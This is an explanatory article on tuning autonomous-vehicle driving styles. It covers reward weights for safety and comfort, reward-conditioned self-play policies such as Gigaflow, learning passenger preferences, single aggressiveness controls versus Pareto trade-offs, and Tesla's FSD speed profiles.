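More recent work tends to cap danger and leave comfort in the reward, as in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026). *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) capped violations of rules such as "never collide" and "stay on the road". In the CARLA simulator, the version with the strict cap had a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.262 for ordinary reinforcement learning, but results varied so much between the three seeds that chance could explain the difference. The policies also drove poorly, completing on average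 8% of their route with the strict cap and 24% with a looser one. The strict version's reported cost was 0.25, apparently far above its cap of 0.02, so setting a cap doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will meet it.

A policy can meet its cap and still make passengers very uncomfortable at times, because the cap applies to an average. On a 12-minute trip, a limit of 1% harsh braking allows 7 seconds of it, enough for two stops from 50 km/h at 4 m/s². *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) similarly notes that capping the long-term cost need not prevent individual hazardous actions, especially early in training.

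### Putting the objectives in strict order

Another approach ranks the objectives instead of weighting them. Under a strict, or lexicographic, order with safety first, the policy picks the safest action and uses the next objective only to break ties, so no amount of comfort or saved time can make up for a higher crash risk.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) ranks five objectives from most to least important: safety, keeping clear of risks, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The network estimates the future reward for each objective separately. If this order were applied strictly, the car could stand still, because waiting might give it slightly more clearance and clearance outranks progress. The researchers therefore treat two actions as equal on an objective when they differ on it by less than a set tolerance.

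At CARLA junctions without traffic lights, the policy crossed successfully in 64% of runs and collided in 35% in the densest traffic tested. A comparable policy trained on a weighted sum of the same objectives succeeded in 43% and collided in 54%. Ordering the objectives helped, but both policies crashed far too often for real use. *LexiSafe* (2026) also found an advantage for ordering in another driving simulator, where raising the weight on crashes from 10 to 5,000 did not reliably reduce violations.

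Abouelazm and colleagues report no comfort results, and their order does little to protect passengers. Comfort comes last, so it affects the policy's choice only when the remaining actions make about equal progress. If braking harder saves more time than the tolerance, the car brakes harder, however unpleasant that is. Putting comfort above progress would cause the opposite problem, since a car can nearly always make the ride a little smoother by going slower. A strict order suits the choice between safety and comfort, but most passengers would accept some discomfort to save enough time, and a strict order can't represent that trade-off.

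### When should a car break its comfort limits?

Comfort limits can be dangerous in an emergency. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h stopped just in time for a child 19 metres ahead by braking at 8 m/s². If its braking is limited to 2.5 m/s² and can build up no faster than 1.5 m/s³, the car hits the child at about 48 km/h. Stopping within these limits takes about 50 metres, plus the distance the car covers before it reacts.

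A car could instead have two sets of limits, one for comfort in ordinary driving and a wider one set by its tyres and brakes. At each step, the software would check whether the car can still avoid a collision within the comfort limits, and switch to the wider ones only if it can't.

The system should widen the comfort limits early and only as far as necessary. To stop from 50 km/h for an obstacle 30 metres away, a car needs to brake at 3.2 m/s². If it waits a second before braking, it needs 6.0 m/s². But acting on every possible danger would produce false alarms, and each of those would jolt the passengers and might cause the car behind to hit them.

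Mo and colleagues simulated motorway driving with a separate safety supervisor that checked each planned movement and replaced it if it would lead to a collision or take the car off the road. The supervisor stepped in at 1.6% of the steps during learning, or roughly 9,000 times. Across learning and evaluation, the car exceeded its normal motion limits during only 16 interventions, so avoiding danger rarely required exceeding them.

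The car exceeded the limits at another 90 steps because the planner had failed to find a solution and the simple backup command that replaced its plan ignored the limits. Across all these cases, the highest lateral acceleration was 11.7 m/s², compared with a limit of 2.2 m/s² and more than ordinary tyres can provide. Mo and colleagues want to enforce the normal limits in both the backup and the supervisor. That makes sense for the backup, since a failed calculation doesn't justify a harsh manoeuvre. For the supervisor, the limits of the tyres and brakes would be a better choice, since the comfort limits could prevent it from avoiding a crash.

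Replacing unsafe actions with fixed responses such as hard braking can make driving more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter that did this, and its collision rate was 0.408, compared with 0.262 for the policy without a filter. They attribute the higher rate to the filter's sudden stops.

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* warns that frequent overrides can also teach a policy to rely on them. A policy that approaches every crossing too fast may never crash in training because the override always brakes in time, but its passengers would get an emergency stop whenever someone crosses. Penalizing each override in the reward gives the policy an incentive to slow down before one is needed.

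## Can one policy offer many driving styles?

Braoui and colleagues trained their fast and comfortable policies separately. A company that offered five styles this way would have to train and test five networks, and could not easily offer styles in between. With reward conditioning, developers train one policy under many reward weights and give it the weights as an input. After training, they can change its style by changing those weights.

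### How reward conditioning works

The best-known example is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) present in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. It trains by self-play, which means that copies of one neural network control all the moving road users in a simulated town, up to 150 at once. The network learns from the experience of nearly all of them. Training works as follows:

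1. At the start of each simulated drive, the simulator draws a separate set of reward weights at random for each car. The weight for collisions can be anything from 0 to 3, for example, and the weight for comfort anything from 0 to 0.1.
2. Each car's copy of the network receives that car's weights as an input, along with its speed, the road layout and the positions of nearby vehicles. It receives neither the weights nor the destinations of other cars.
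3. The simulator scores each car with its own weights, so the same hard stop may lose one car half a point and another car nothing.
4. Training adjusts the shared network to raise all of these scores. Because the best manoeuvre depends on the weights, the network learns to drive differently when they change.
5. After training, the developers set the weights by hand to get the style they want.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

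The random weights also make the traffic more varied. Some cars drive cautiously, others often run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. The network has to learn to cope with all of them without knowing in advance how each one drives.

For careful driving, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the weights for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights to their maximum, and the comfort weight to half its maximum. When every car ran the same policy with these settings, cars averaged about 3 million kilometres between incidents. Because the test included no human drivers, this figure is weak evidence of how often the policy would crash among them.

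Gigaflow's network has no memory of earlier moments, so new weights take effect at its next decision. In principle, a passenger who started to feel sick could switch to a gentler style halfway through a trip.

### What the comfort weight controls

At each step, Gigaflow's comfort term counts how many of three limits the car exceeds: 3 m/s² of longitudinal acceleration, 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, and 5 m/s³ of jerk. The penalty is

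comfort weight × number of limits exceeded

Three projects have adapted this design. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues use it in training policies that drive from camera images (*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, 2026). Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues use it to create varied traffic for a benchmark (*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, 2026). Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run it on a real car (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026). Their comfort term has no jerk limit, while the other two projects kept all three limits.

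| Project | Range of comfort weight | Length of a step | Largest penalty per second for one exceeded limit | Careful setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 0 to 0.1 | 0.3 s | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Rowe and colleagues | 0 to 0.05 | 0.3 s | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | 0 to 0.0333 | 0.1 s | 0.33 | 0.0333 |
| Sisask and colleagues | 0 to 0.01 | 0.1 s | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The weights look very different partly because the steps differ in length. Distelzweig and colleagues use the same range per second as Gigaflow. The Tartu penalty is also less lenient than it looks, because reaching a waypoint earns only 0.25 points there, compared with 1 in Gigaflow.

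In all four projects, the comfort weight has no effect below the acceleration and jerk limits. A car that brakes at 2.9 m/s² is not penalized even at the highest weight, although participants in the study by de Winkel and colleagues would have rated that acceleration "Terrible". The jerk limit is also loose. Gigaflow's policy can build up acceleration at 4 m/s³ without a penalty, while the aggressive comfort envelope of Bae and colleagues allows only 1.5 m/s³.

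For most cars in Gigaflow, the comfort weight has no direct effect on how hard they accelerate once they are pulling away. The simulator caps forward acceleration at 2.5 m/s² times a random factor between 0.67 and 1.5, so only about 30% of cars can exceed the 3 m/s² comfort limit. The network receives this factor as an input, so a developer could get gentler starts by lowering the cap instead. The lowest cap in training is 1.7 m/s², still well above the 0.6 to 0.9 m/s² of Johansson and colleagues' defensive style.

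Even above the limits, when harder driving would only save time, the comfort weight mostly allows or prevents it rather than adjusting it gradually. Braking from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² instead of 3 saves 0.6 seconds. In Gigaflow, reaching a goal one second later lowers its value by about 0.0033 points, and a car has at most four goals ahead of it, so the harder stop gains at most 0.008 points. But it exceeds the acceleration limit for about 12 steps, and the comfort weight is subtracted at each one. Harder braking is therefore worthwhile only if the weight is below about 0.0007, which is less than 1% of the range.

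The comfort weight matters more when a crash is possible. With Gigaflow's careful setting, a collision at 50 km/h loses 4.4 points and a full stop at 4 m/s² loses about 0.6. Leaving aside the goals that a crashed car would miss, braking that hard raises the expected score only if it lowers the chance of such a crash by more than 13 percentage points. At the maximum comfort weight, the reduction would have to be 26 percentage points. A passenger who asks for more comfort could therefore get a car that is less likely to brake hard for a possible danger.

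### Do the controls work?

Sisask and colleagues recorded events during the last tenth of a training run to check whether the weights changed how cars drove. Cars with a very low weight for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, had no visible effect.

Very low collision weights had a clear effect on collisions. Cars with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions. If the weights had no effect, the figure would be about 19%, the share of random pairs with at least one such car. A pair with one low-weight car was about 3.6 times as likely to collide as a pair with none. Part of this excess may come from repeat collisions, since cars with a weight below 0.5 keep driving after a crash while the others stop.

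When one car had a low collision weight, the other car's weight made little difference. Choosing the most careful setting therefore gives a passenger only limited protection from reckless drivers.

The lane-position control was the most even. The simulator gave each car a preferred distance from the lane centre, up to 30 centimetres to either side, and the cars mostly drove close to it. This control sets a target, whereas the collision and off-road weights set the penalty for a mistake, and raising a penalty changes little once it is high enough to make the mistake a bad choice.

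Unlike Sisask and colleagues, Distelzweig and colleagues published such a check for comfort. They started from a "normal" style, changed one setting at a time, and tested each version in 1,000 busy traffic scenes from Waymo recordings, with simple rule-based cars as the other traffic. A comfort violation is one limit exceeded for one 0.1-second step.

| Setting changed | At-fault collisions | Comfort violations per run | Mean speed |
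|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal style) | 3.7% | 0.62 | 8.95 m/s |
| Comfort weight from 0.015 to 0 | 3.9% | 5.12 | 9.79 m/s |
| Collision weight from 3 to 0.3 | 4.9% | 0.47 | 9.16 m/s |
| Time-to-collision threshold from 3 s to 0 | 4.8% | 0.23 | 9.69 m/s |
| Speed limit from 72 to 36 km/h | 3.6% | 4.83 | 6.72 m/s |

The comfort weight works. Removing it raised the mean speed by 9% and made violations eight times as common, with almost no change in collisions. At these speeds, an 8-kilometre trip would take 14 minutes 54 seconds with the comfort weight and 13 minutes 37 seconds without it. The difference on a real trip could be larger or smaller, because the researchers chose short, busy scenes. Even without the comfort weight, the car exceeded the limits for at most about half a second per run.

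Removing the time-to-collision threshold saved almost as much time but reduced safety. Lowering the collision weight was a worse trade-off, increasing speed by 2% and collisions by about a third. These two changes added only 11 and 12 collisions in 1,000 scenes, so chance could explain part of the increase.

The control for lane alignment had no measurable effect. When Distelzweig and colleagues cut its reward weight to about a fiftieth, the car stayed aligned just as well, probably because other reward terms already favoured alignment.

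### Why the cautious style was rougher

Distelzweig and colleagues also combined the settings into three styles.

| | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 162 km/h | 72 km/h | 36 km/h |
| Collision weight | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Comfort weight | 0 | 0.015 | 0.0333 |
| Time-to-collision threshold | 1 s | 3 s | 8 s |

The aggressive style had the most collisions, as expected, and the other two had equally few. The cautious style broke the comfort limits far more often than the normal one, even though its comfort weight was more than twice as high. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the car repeatedly slowing down to stay under its low speed limit and adjusting its speed to keep a large gap.

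The reward encourages this roughness because a car loses 0.1 points for each step it spends above its speed limit. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s when the limit is 10 m/s (36 km/h). Braking at 3 m/s² takes 1.7 seconds and loses 1.67 points for speeding. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 1.25 seconds and loses 1.44 points, including the normal style's comfort penalty. The scenes start from recorded traffic, so a car with this limit may often start above it.

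The cautious style may also be unusual because the network rarely trained on settings like it. The style sets seven of the ten inputs to their maximum. The simulator draws the inputs at random, and all seven fall in the top tenth of their ranges only once in 10 million draws. Training ran for 100 billion steps, or roughly a billion drives, so only about a hundred drives came that close to the cautious setting. A network can often generalise from similar settings, but developers should test the exact combination they plan to offer.

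Some of the cautious cars' behaviour would annoy passengers and other drivers. One waited at the entrance to a junction for the whole run, although the human driver in the recording had crossed immediately. Another reversed to make room for an aggressive car turning across its path.

### Unfamiliar traffic

Policies trained by self-play can adapt too closely to driving among copies of themselves. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy without reward conditioning and tested it in the same busy scenes with three kinds of traffic. It caused a collision in 0.5% of scenes when copies of itself drove the other cars, 4.0% when the other cars followed simple rules, and 21.2% when they replayed recorded human driving.

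The last figure partly reflects an unfair test, because replayed cars can't brake or swerve to avoid a collision. Two rule-based planners caused collisions in only 3 to 4% of the same scenes, but they were so hesitant that they reached their goal in at most 21% of them, compared with 64% for the self-play policy.

The results of Distelzweig and colleagues give little support to their view that reward conditioning is a good solution because training exposes the policy to many kinds of driver. In rule-based traffic, their conditioned policy at its normal setting caused collisions in 3.7% of scenes, only slightly fewer than the 4.0% without conditioning. The comparison is rough because the two policies also had different rewards and actions.

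Gigaflow did much better. It was involved in 187 collisions in about 44,000 short scenes based on Waymo recordings, a rate of 0.43%, compared with 2.2% for the better of the two Tartu policies in the same kind of test. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched all 187 collisions and judged that Gigaflow could have avoided only five. Both policies use reward conditioning, so conditioning alone can't explain Gigaflow's success. Gigaflow trained on about 9,500 years of driving, while the better Tartu policy trained on 57 years and had a network about a tenth of the size.

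Some of the Tartu policy's faults came from gaps in its reward. Sisask and colleagues tested it with the penalty for running red lights at its maximum. In 16% of the violations they reviewed, the car had steered into the oncoming lane to get round the stop line, because the penalty applied only to crossing that line. The reward also had no term for giving way to pedestrians, so a nervous passenger had no setting to make the car behave better at crossings. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of tests. When one was already crossing, it drove across in front of them in 15%.

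### Inferring the weights from a driver

Most passengers could not say what comfort weight they want. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights until the policy's driving matches a recording of an ideal human driver as closely as possible. Inferring the reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

Markus Kuderer, Shilpa Gulati and Wolfram Burgard used it in 2015 to learn driving styles from real drivers. Their method describes each drive by a few features, such as acceleration and jerk, and looks for the weights under which the best planned drive has the same features as the driver's. If the planned drive has more jerk than the driver's, the software raises the penalty on jerk and plans again.

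In the earlier model of pulling away, the weights on delay and discomfort, w_t and w_c, determined the best acceleration a. A driver's acceleration therefore reveals their comfort weight relative to their delay weight:

w_c = w_t/(2a²)

The harder a driver pulls away, the lower the inferred comfort weight.

The inference goes wrong if the driver had a reason other than comfort for driving that way. A driver who wants to accelerate at 2 m/s² may manage only 1 m/s² behind a slow lorry. If the model leaves out the lorry, it will set the driver's comfort weight four times too high. Even a correct inference describes how the person drives, and most people prefer to be driven more gently than they drive themselves.

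### Asking passengers to compare rides

A car can instead learn from what people say as passengers. Ratings are quick to collect, but one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Asking which of two rides someone preferred avoids this problem. A common model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the chance that a person prefers ride A to ride B as

1/(1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

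The software then looks for the weights that make the person's actual choices most likely.

In the earlier example, a passenger chooses between stopping and pulling away at 1 m/s² and doing so 7 seconds quicker at 2 m/s². With a delay weight of 1, a passenger with a comfort weight of 0.25 has no preference, so the model predicts an even split. It predicts that a passenger with a comfort weight of 0.3 will choose the gentler option about 80% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.125 only about 3% of the time. A few such choices are enough to distinguish the passenger with a weight of 0.125 from the other two, but distinguishing 0.25 from 0.3 takes many more.

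Learning many weights requires many comparisons. Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so placing each of Gigaflow's 12 settings in one of four levels would take at least 24 comparisons. A commuter who compared each day's morning and evening rides would need about five working weeks. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues reduced the number of questions by choosing each pair of simulated drives so that the answer would rule out as many candidate weights as possible. Developers could also fix the safety weights and ask only about comfort and time, which would be quicker and safer.

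### What imitation inherits

Human driving data can also keep a self-play policy from developing strange habits. In 2024, Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky trained one network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then trained a second by self-play with a penalty for acting differently from the first. The second network reached its goal in 93% of cases and collided in 3%. Cornelisse and colleagues returned to the idea in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), again using about half an hour of driving. Sisask and colleagues see this approach as a way to teach behaviour that is hard to define in a reward, such as giving way at a stop line.

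Half an hour of driving is enough to show ordinary habits but not rare events. At the rate of the 8-kilometre city trip, it contains fewer than 30 stops and most likely no emergency. The policy also copies the human drivers' bad habits unless the reward penalises them. A strong penalty for differing from those drivers will limit how far a passenger can change the style.

A policy that imitates human drivers also learns what those drivers expected of other people. Distelzweig and colleagues tested SMART, a model trained to imitate the drivers in Waymo's recordings. Of the policies they tested, it scored highest on a standard measure of similarity to human driving. In the busy scenes, it caused a collision in 4.3% of runs when driving among copies of itself, but in 35.7% when driving among the cautious cars. Human drivers rarely stop for no visible reason, so the model probably had few examples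 of how to respond when the car ahead does.

Imitating human drivers did not make the ride smooth either. SMART exceeded an average of about 1.5 of the three comfort limits per step, far more than the drivers it learned from could plausibly have done. It copies where people drive, but it assembles its path from half-second pieces, and the acceleration can jump where two pieces meet.

### Asking for a style in words

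Passengers may find it easier to describe a style than to choose weights or compare rides. *PADriver* (Kou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model images of the traffic and a written description of the style the passenger wants. The model describes the scene, estimates how dangerous the possible actions are, and picks one that suits the requested style. It can pick a somewhat riskier action for a passenger in a hurry than for a nervous passenger.

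The researchers tested it in Highway-Env, a simple motorway simulator in which the usual choices are to speed up, slow down, change lanes or carry on. A separate controller turns each choice into steering and acceleration. The words can therefore change how often the car overtakes, but how abrupt a lane change feels depends largely on the controller.

### Tests with people in the car

The four self-play projects tested their policies in simulators and on recorded data, without passengers. Their comfort figures are therefore counts of exceeded limits and don't measure how people felt.

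Mariah Schrum and colleagues tested another personalised system with people in *MAVERIC* (2023). Their network summarised a person's driving in a few numbers, which then adjusted an ordinary controller. Across two studies with 54 people in total, participants rated the personalised car as closer to their own level of aggressiveness. These ratings show that the car could match a style, but not that it gave people the ride they wanted.

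Can Cui and colleagues at Purdue University tested Talk2Drive, a language-controlled system, on a real car. People could tell it to drive faster or say that they were in a hurry, and a language model turned this into driving commands. When the system also remembered what a person had asked for before, people took over up to 65% less often. But takeovers are a crude measure of comfort, since someone may put up with an unpleasant ride without touching the controls. The measure also can't be used in driverless taxis, where passengers have no controls to take over.

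## Why is one aggressiveness setting not enough?

Gigaflow's policy has 12 settings, far more than most passengers would want to adjust. A single control from gentle to aggressive would be easy to understand, but it would change many parts of the driving at once, and some of those changes save much more time than others for the same discomfort.

### What one setting changes

The Intelligent Driver Model, which Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000, describes how a car drives within its lane. Many traffic simulators use it. Its rule is

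acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, s is the distance to the car ahead, and Δv is how fast that distance is shrinking. The five parameters that make up a driving style are the desired speed v₀, the maximum acceleration a, the comfortable braking rate b, the time gap T, and the distance s₀ that the car keeps at a standstill. On an empty road the last term disappears, so the car pulls away at nearly a and eases off as it approaches v₀. Behind another car, it slows down when s is too short compared with the target s*.

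The parameters also affect each other. At a steady speed, the model keeps a distance of

(s₀ + vT)/√(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

A car following at 50 km/h, with a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a standstill distance of 2 metres, stays 41 metres back if its desired speed is 55 km/h, but only 32 metres back if its desired speed is 60 km/h. Raising the desired speed would therefore also make the car follow more closely, even if the control appears to change only the speed.

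Arne Kesting, Treiber and Helbing added a rule for lane changes in 2007, called MOBIL. It compares the acceleration of three cars before and after a possible lane change, and the car moves over if

own gain + p × (gain of the new follower + gain of the old follower) > threshold

The politeness factor p sets how much weight the car gives to its effect on other drivers. Suppose that moving out from behind a lorry would raise the car's acceleration by 0.5 m/s². The driver behind in the new lane would lose 1.2 m/s², and the driver behind in the old lane would gain 0.2 m/s². If the net gain, with the other drivers' changes weighted by p, must exceed a threshold of 0.1 m/s², the car changes lanes when p is below 0.4. A separate safety rule forbids the change if the new follower would have to brake too hard.

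A designer could tie all these parameters to one setting from 0 to 1. The values in this table are illustrative and change evenly between the two ends.

| Parameter | Setting 0 (gentle) | Setting 1 (aggressive) |
|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | 50 km/h | 55 km/h |
| Acceleration and braking | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Time gap | 2 s | 1 s |
| Politeness factor | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Some effects of this setting are gradual and others are sudden. Acceleration rises a little with every step, but the car in the example stays behind the lorry at settings up to 0.25 and overtakes at any higher setting. A passenger who raises the setting slightly to save a few seconds at the lights may be surprised when the car overtakes.

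### A controller with one number

Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, built a controller with a single aggressiveness number κ between 0 and 1. The car chooses its acceleration and steering to keep this cost low:

(1 − κ) × safety cost + κ × efficiency cost

The safety cost rises when the time to collision is short and when the car strays from its lane. The efficiency cost is the square of the difference between the car's speed and the maximum speed.

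This formula has no term for comfort, although Hang and colleagues say that elderly or pregnant passengers would want a more comfortable ride. Such a passenger can choose a low κ to get a larger safety margin, but can't ask for softer braking. A commuter who chooses a high κ gains time by giving up safety margin. At κ = 1 the safety and lane-keeping terms both disappear, so the formula also does less to keep an aggressive car in the middle of its lane.

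The researchers tested the controller with three simulated cars turning left at a junction without traffic lights. When two cars' paths cross, they define time to collision as the difference between the times at which the cars would reach the crossing point. The table shows the lowest time to collision between the first two cars, in the version where one car decides first and the other responds.

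| κ of car 1 | κ of car 2 | Lowest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 46.6 s |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 s |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5.4 s |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 s |

In Hang and colleagues' tests, the time to collision rose from 3.8 to 5.4 seconds when only car 1 became more aggressive, from 0.5 to 0.8, although they conclude that it falls as aggressiveness rises. The increase is probably because a car that clearly goes first clears the junction sooner. The dangerous case was when both cars were aggressive and neither gave way early. Each result comes from a single test, so the exact figures mean little, but a passenger who chooses 0.8 could get a comfortable margin or a near miss, depending on the other car.

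### Seconds gained for each unit of discomfort

The main argument against a single setting is that some parts of driving style save much more time than others. By the stop-time formula, raising the acceleration from 1 to 2 m/s² saves 3.5 seconds each time the car pulls away from a stop and speeds up to 50 km/h. Cutting the time gap from 2 seconds to 1 saves only about one second over the whole trip.

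The next table uses the 8-kilometre city trip with ten stops, now with six street corners of 15-metre radius added. Each row changes one aspect of the driving and keeps everything else gentle.

| Change | Time saved on the trip | Increase in peak acceleration | Seconds saved per extra m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising at 55 km/h instead of 50 | 38 s | none | – |
| Pulling away at 2 m/s² instead of 1 | 35 s | 1.0 m/s² | 35 |
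| Braking at 2 m/s² instead of 1 | 35 s | 1.0 m/s² | 35 |
| Cornering at 25 km/h instead of 20 | 14 s | 1.2 m/s² | 12 |
| Time gap of 1 s instead of 2 | 1 s | none | – |
| Changing lanes in 3.6 s instead of 8.1 | almost none | 1.4 m/s² | almost 0 |

Peak acceleration is only a rough measure of discomfort. It doesn't capture the unease of following closely, and passengers in the experiment by de Winkel and colleagues disliked sideways acceleration somewhat more than forward acceleration. Accounting for both would make the lower rows of the table look even worse. Cruising faster appears to have no downside in the table because all steady speeds feel the same to the inner ear, but it raises the risk to pedestrians and is an option only where the speed limit allows.

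On a road where 55 km/h is legal, a passenger who is late and prone to motion sickness would do well to cruise at 55 and keep acceleration and braking at 1 m/s². The trip is 38 seconds shorter than at setting 0. The motion sickness dose from the stops rises by about 5% because speeding up and slowing down takes a little longer.

The passenger can't get this combination with the single control. Keeping the increase in dose to 5% limits the passenger to a setting of 0.09, where the car cruises at 50.5 km/h, accelerates at 1.09 m/s² and saves only 15 seconds. At a setting of 1, the car cruises at 55 km/h, but the dose is 48% higher than at setting 0.

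A passenger who wanted about the same total saving and didn't mind a slightly higher dose would lose less. A setting of 0.25 also saves about 38 seconds but raises the dose by 13% instead of 5%. A single control therefore works tolerably for passengers with average tastes and works worst for those who care strongly about one thing.

### When the gentle end is rougher

A gentler setting can also make the ride harsher, which a single scale does not account for. Suppose a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model is driving at 50 km/h with a desired speed of 60 km/h, and another car moves in 18 metres ahead at the same speed. With a time gap of 1 second and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the car brakes at 0.5 m/s². With the more cautious values of 3 seconds and 1 m/s², it brakes at 5.4 m/s², because 18 metres is far below its target distance. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing later changed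 the model to soften this reaction.

Learned policies can show the same reversal. In tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, the cautious driving style broke the comfort limits more often than the normal one. At the aggressive end, a car that drives too fast for the timing of coordinated traffic lights has to brake for more red lights and arrives no earlier.

These reversals are a better reason to test the ends of a scale than to abandon it. A designer can make the car widen a shortened gap slowly, or end the scale before the reversal begins. Some settings also stop having any effect beyond a certain point, and the scale can end there too.

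### Different roads and different passengers

The right aggressiveness setting changes during a trip. Passengers in the simulator minded brisk braking much more when a pedestrian was crossing, and they felt the same cornering was less well judged in rain. A passenger might want a high speed on a motorway with light traffic and a low one two minutes later on a street with a school.

This is an argument against fixed values of speed and acceleration for each setting. Passengers could still use a single control to choose an overall preference, such as "gentle", and the software could adjust speed and acceleration for rain or a nearby crossing. However, this works only if the software recognises the situation and most passengers would make the same adjustments.

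Passengers also differ in which aspects of driving bother them, which is harder to accommodate than differences in how gentle a ride they want. A passenger who gets carsick might want soft acceleration but not mind a short time gap. One who is nervous in traffic might want a long gap and few lane changes but be happy to accelerate briskly on a clear road. On a single scale, both would choose the gentle end. The carsick passenger would lose about a second to the longer gap, while the nervous passenger would lose 70 seconds on the city trip to gentle acceleration and braking they didn't ask for.

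It is unclear how many people have such mixed preferences. Shah and colleagues sorted the styles their 14 participants chose into three groups, which they called conservative, standard and aggressive. These groups are only weak evidence that speed, smoothness and following distance vary together, in which case one scale would suit most people. The researchers used k-means clustering, which always produces the number of groups requested, even when people are spread evenly, and 14 people are too few to reveal unusual combinations. On the motorway near Stuttgart, passengers who disliked the car's style disagreed about whether it should move left or right, which isn't a matter of aggressiveness.

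A car also couldn't reliably choose the setting by watching how its owner drives, since most people prefer to be driven more gently than they drive. Shah and colleagues describe the styles their participants chose as often inversely related to how those participants drove, but the same pattern could appear if everyone chose a car somewhat gentler than their own driving.

### Outcomes that no weighting selects

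Many controllers, including the one by Hang and colleagues, turn a setting into weights and then choose the driving that minimizes a weighted sum of measures such as delay and discomfort. This method can miss some outcomes on the Pareto front, where neither delay nor discomfort can fall without the other rising.

Suppose a car can drive the next stretch in three styles, and it catches a green light only in the fast one. In the table, discomfort is in points, and w is the number of points that a minute of delay is worth.

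| Style | Delay | Discomfort | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 2 | Total if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 min | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Middle | 2 min | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Gentle | 3 min | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The middle style is on the Pareto front because it is more comfortable than the fast style and quicker than the gentle one, but no weight w on delay gives it the lowest cost. Its cost, 2w + 3, is below the fast style's cost of 6 only if w is below 1.5, and below the gentle style's cost of 3w only if w is above 3. As the passenger moves the control from gentle to fast, the car therefore switches directly from the gentle style to the fast style at w = 2.

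On a graph of discomfort against delay, a straight line from the fast style to the gentle one passes through a discomfort of 2 points at a delay of 2 minutes. The middle style has 3 points of discomfort at the same delay, so it lies above the line. Minimizing a weighted sum of discomfort and delay never selects an outcome above a line between two others, so no choice of weights selects the middle style.

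Some passengers would want the middle style. A passenger with exactly two minutes to spare would still arrive on time and be more comfortable than in the fast style. A passenger who starts to feel sick above 3 points would choose it as the quickest ride they can tolerate. A controller could find the middle style by capping either delay or discomfort and minimising the other, or by minimising the larger of the two penalties instead of their sum. At w = 1.5, the larger penalty is 6 points for the fast style, 4.5 for the gentle one and 3 for the middle one.

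A car could do better on average than the middle style by driving fast on half its trips and gently on the other half. Delay would average 1.5 minutes and discomfort 3 points. But this is little help to a passenger with one appointment, who might get the gentle ride and arrive late.

How often this matters depends on the decision. In the earlier model of pulling away, delay is inversely proportional to acceleration and discomfort is proportional to it. Plotting delay against discomfort gives a smooth curve with no dents, so a weighted sum can select every point on it. Dents appear when the car has only a few distinct options, as when it decides whether to overtake or whether to catch the next green light.

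Weighted sums can't reach the points inside a dent in the Pareto front, but a single control doesn't have to use weighted sums. With only two objectives, the front is a curve, and a well-designed control could cover all of it. But passengers care about at least three things: trip time, motion comfort and perceived safety. The front is then usually a surface, and a control that moves along one line misses most of it, however the designer calculates the settings.

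### Tesla's five speed profiles

An early version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system had three profiles: Chill, Average and Assertive. According to InsideEVs, each profile set following distance, lane changes, behaviour at yellow lights and rolling stops together. Average and Assertive both allowed rolling stops, which are illegal, so a driver who wanted a shorter following distance also got a car that could break the law.

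By April 2025 Tesla offered two controls. One was a profile, with the options Chill, Standard and Hurry. The other set the percentage by which the car could exceed the detected speed limit when it needed to keep up with traffic. According to the manual for some older Model S cars, the maximum speed only limits how fast the car may go, and a driver who wants the car to drive more urgently has to change the profile.

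In October 2025, version 14 of Tesla's FSD combined the speed offset and the driving profile. More assertive profiles now have a higher maximum speed, according to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*. The scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which used to adjust the speed offset, now changes the profile. Version 14 added Sloth, a less assertive profile than Chill, and Mad Max returned shortly afterwards, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026).

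Tesla's five driving profiles link speed to lane changes, so none suits a driver who wants to cruise quickly in one lane. According to Tesla, the car also adjusts for speed limits, other traffic and the past driving of other Teslas. But the driver can't correct the resulting speed without also altering how the car handles lane changes.

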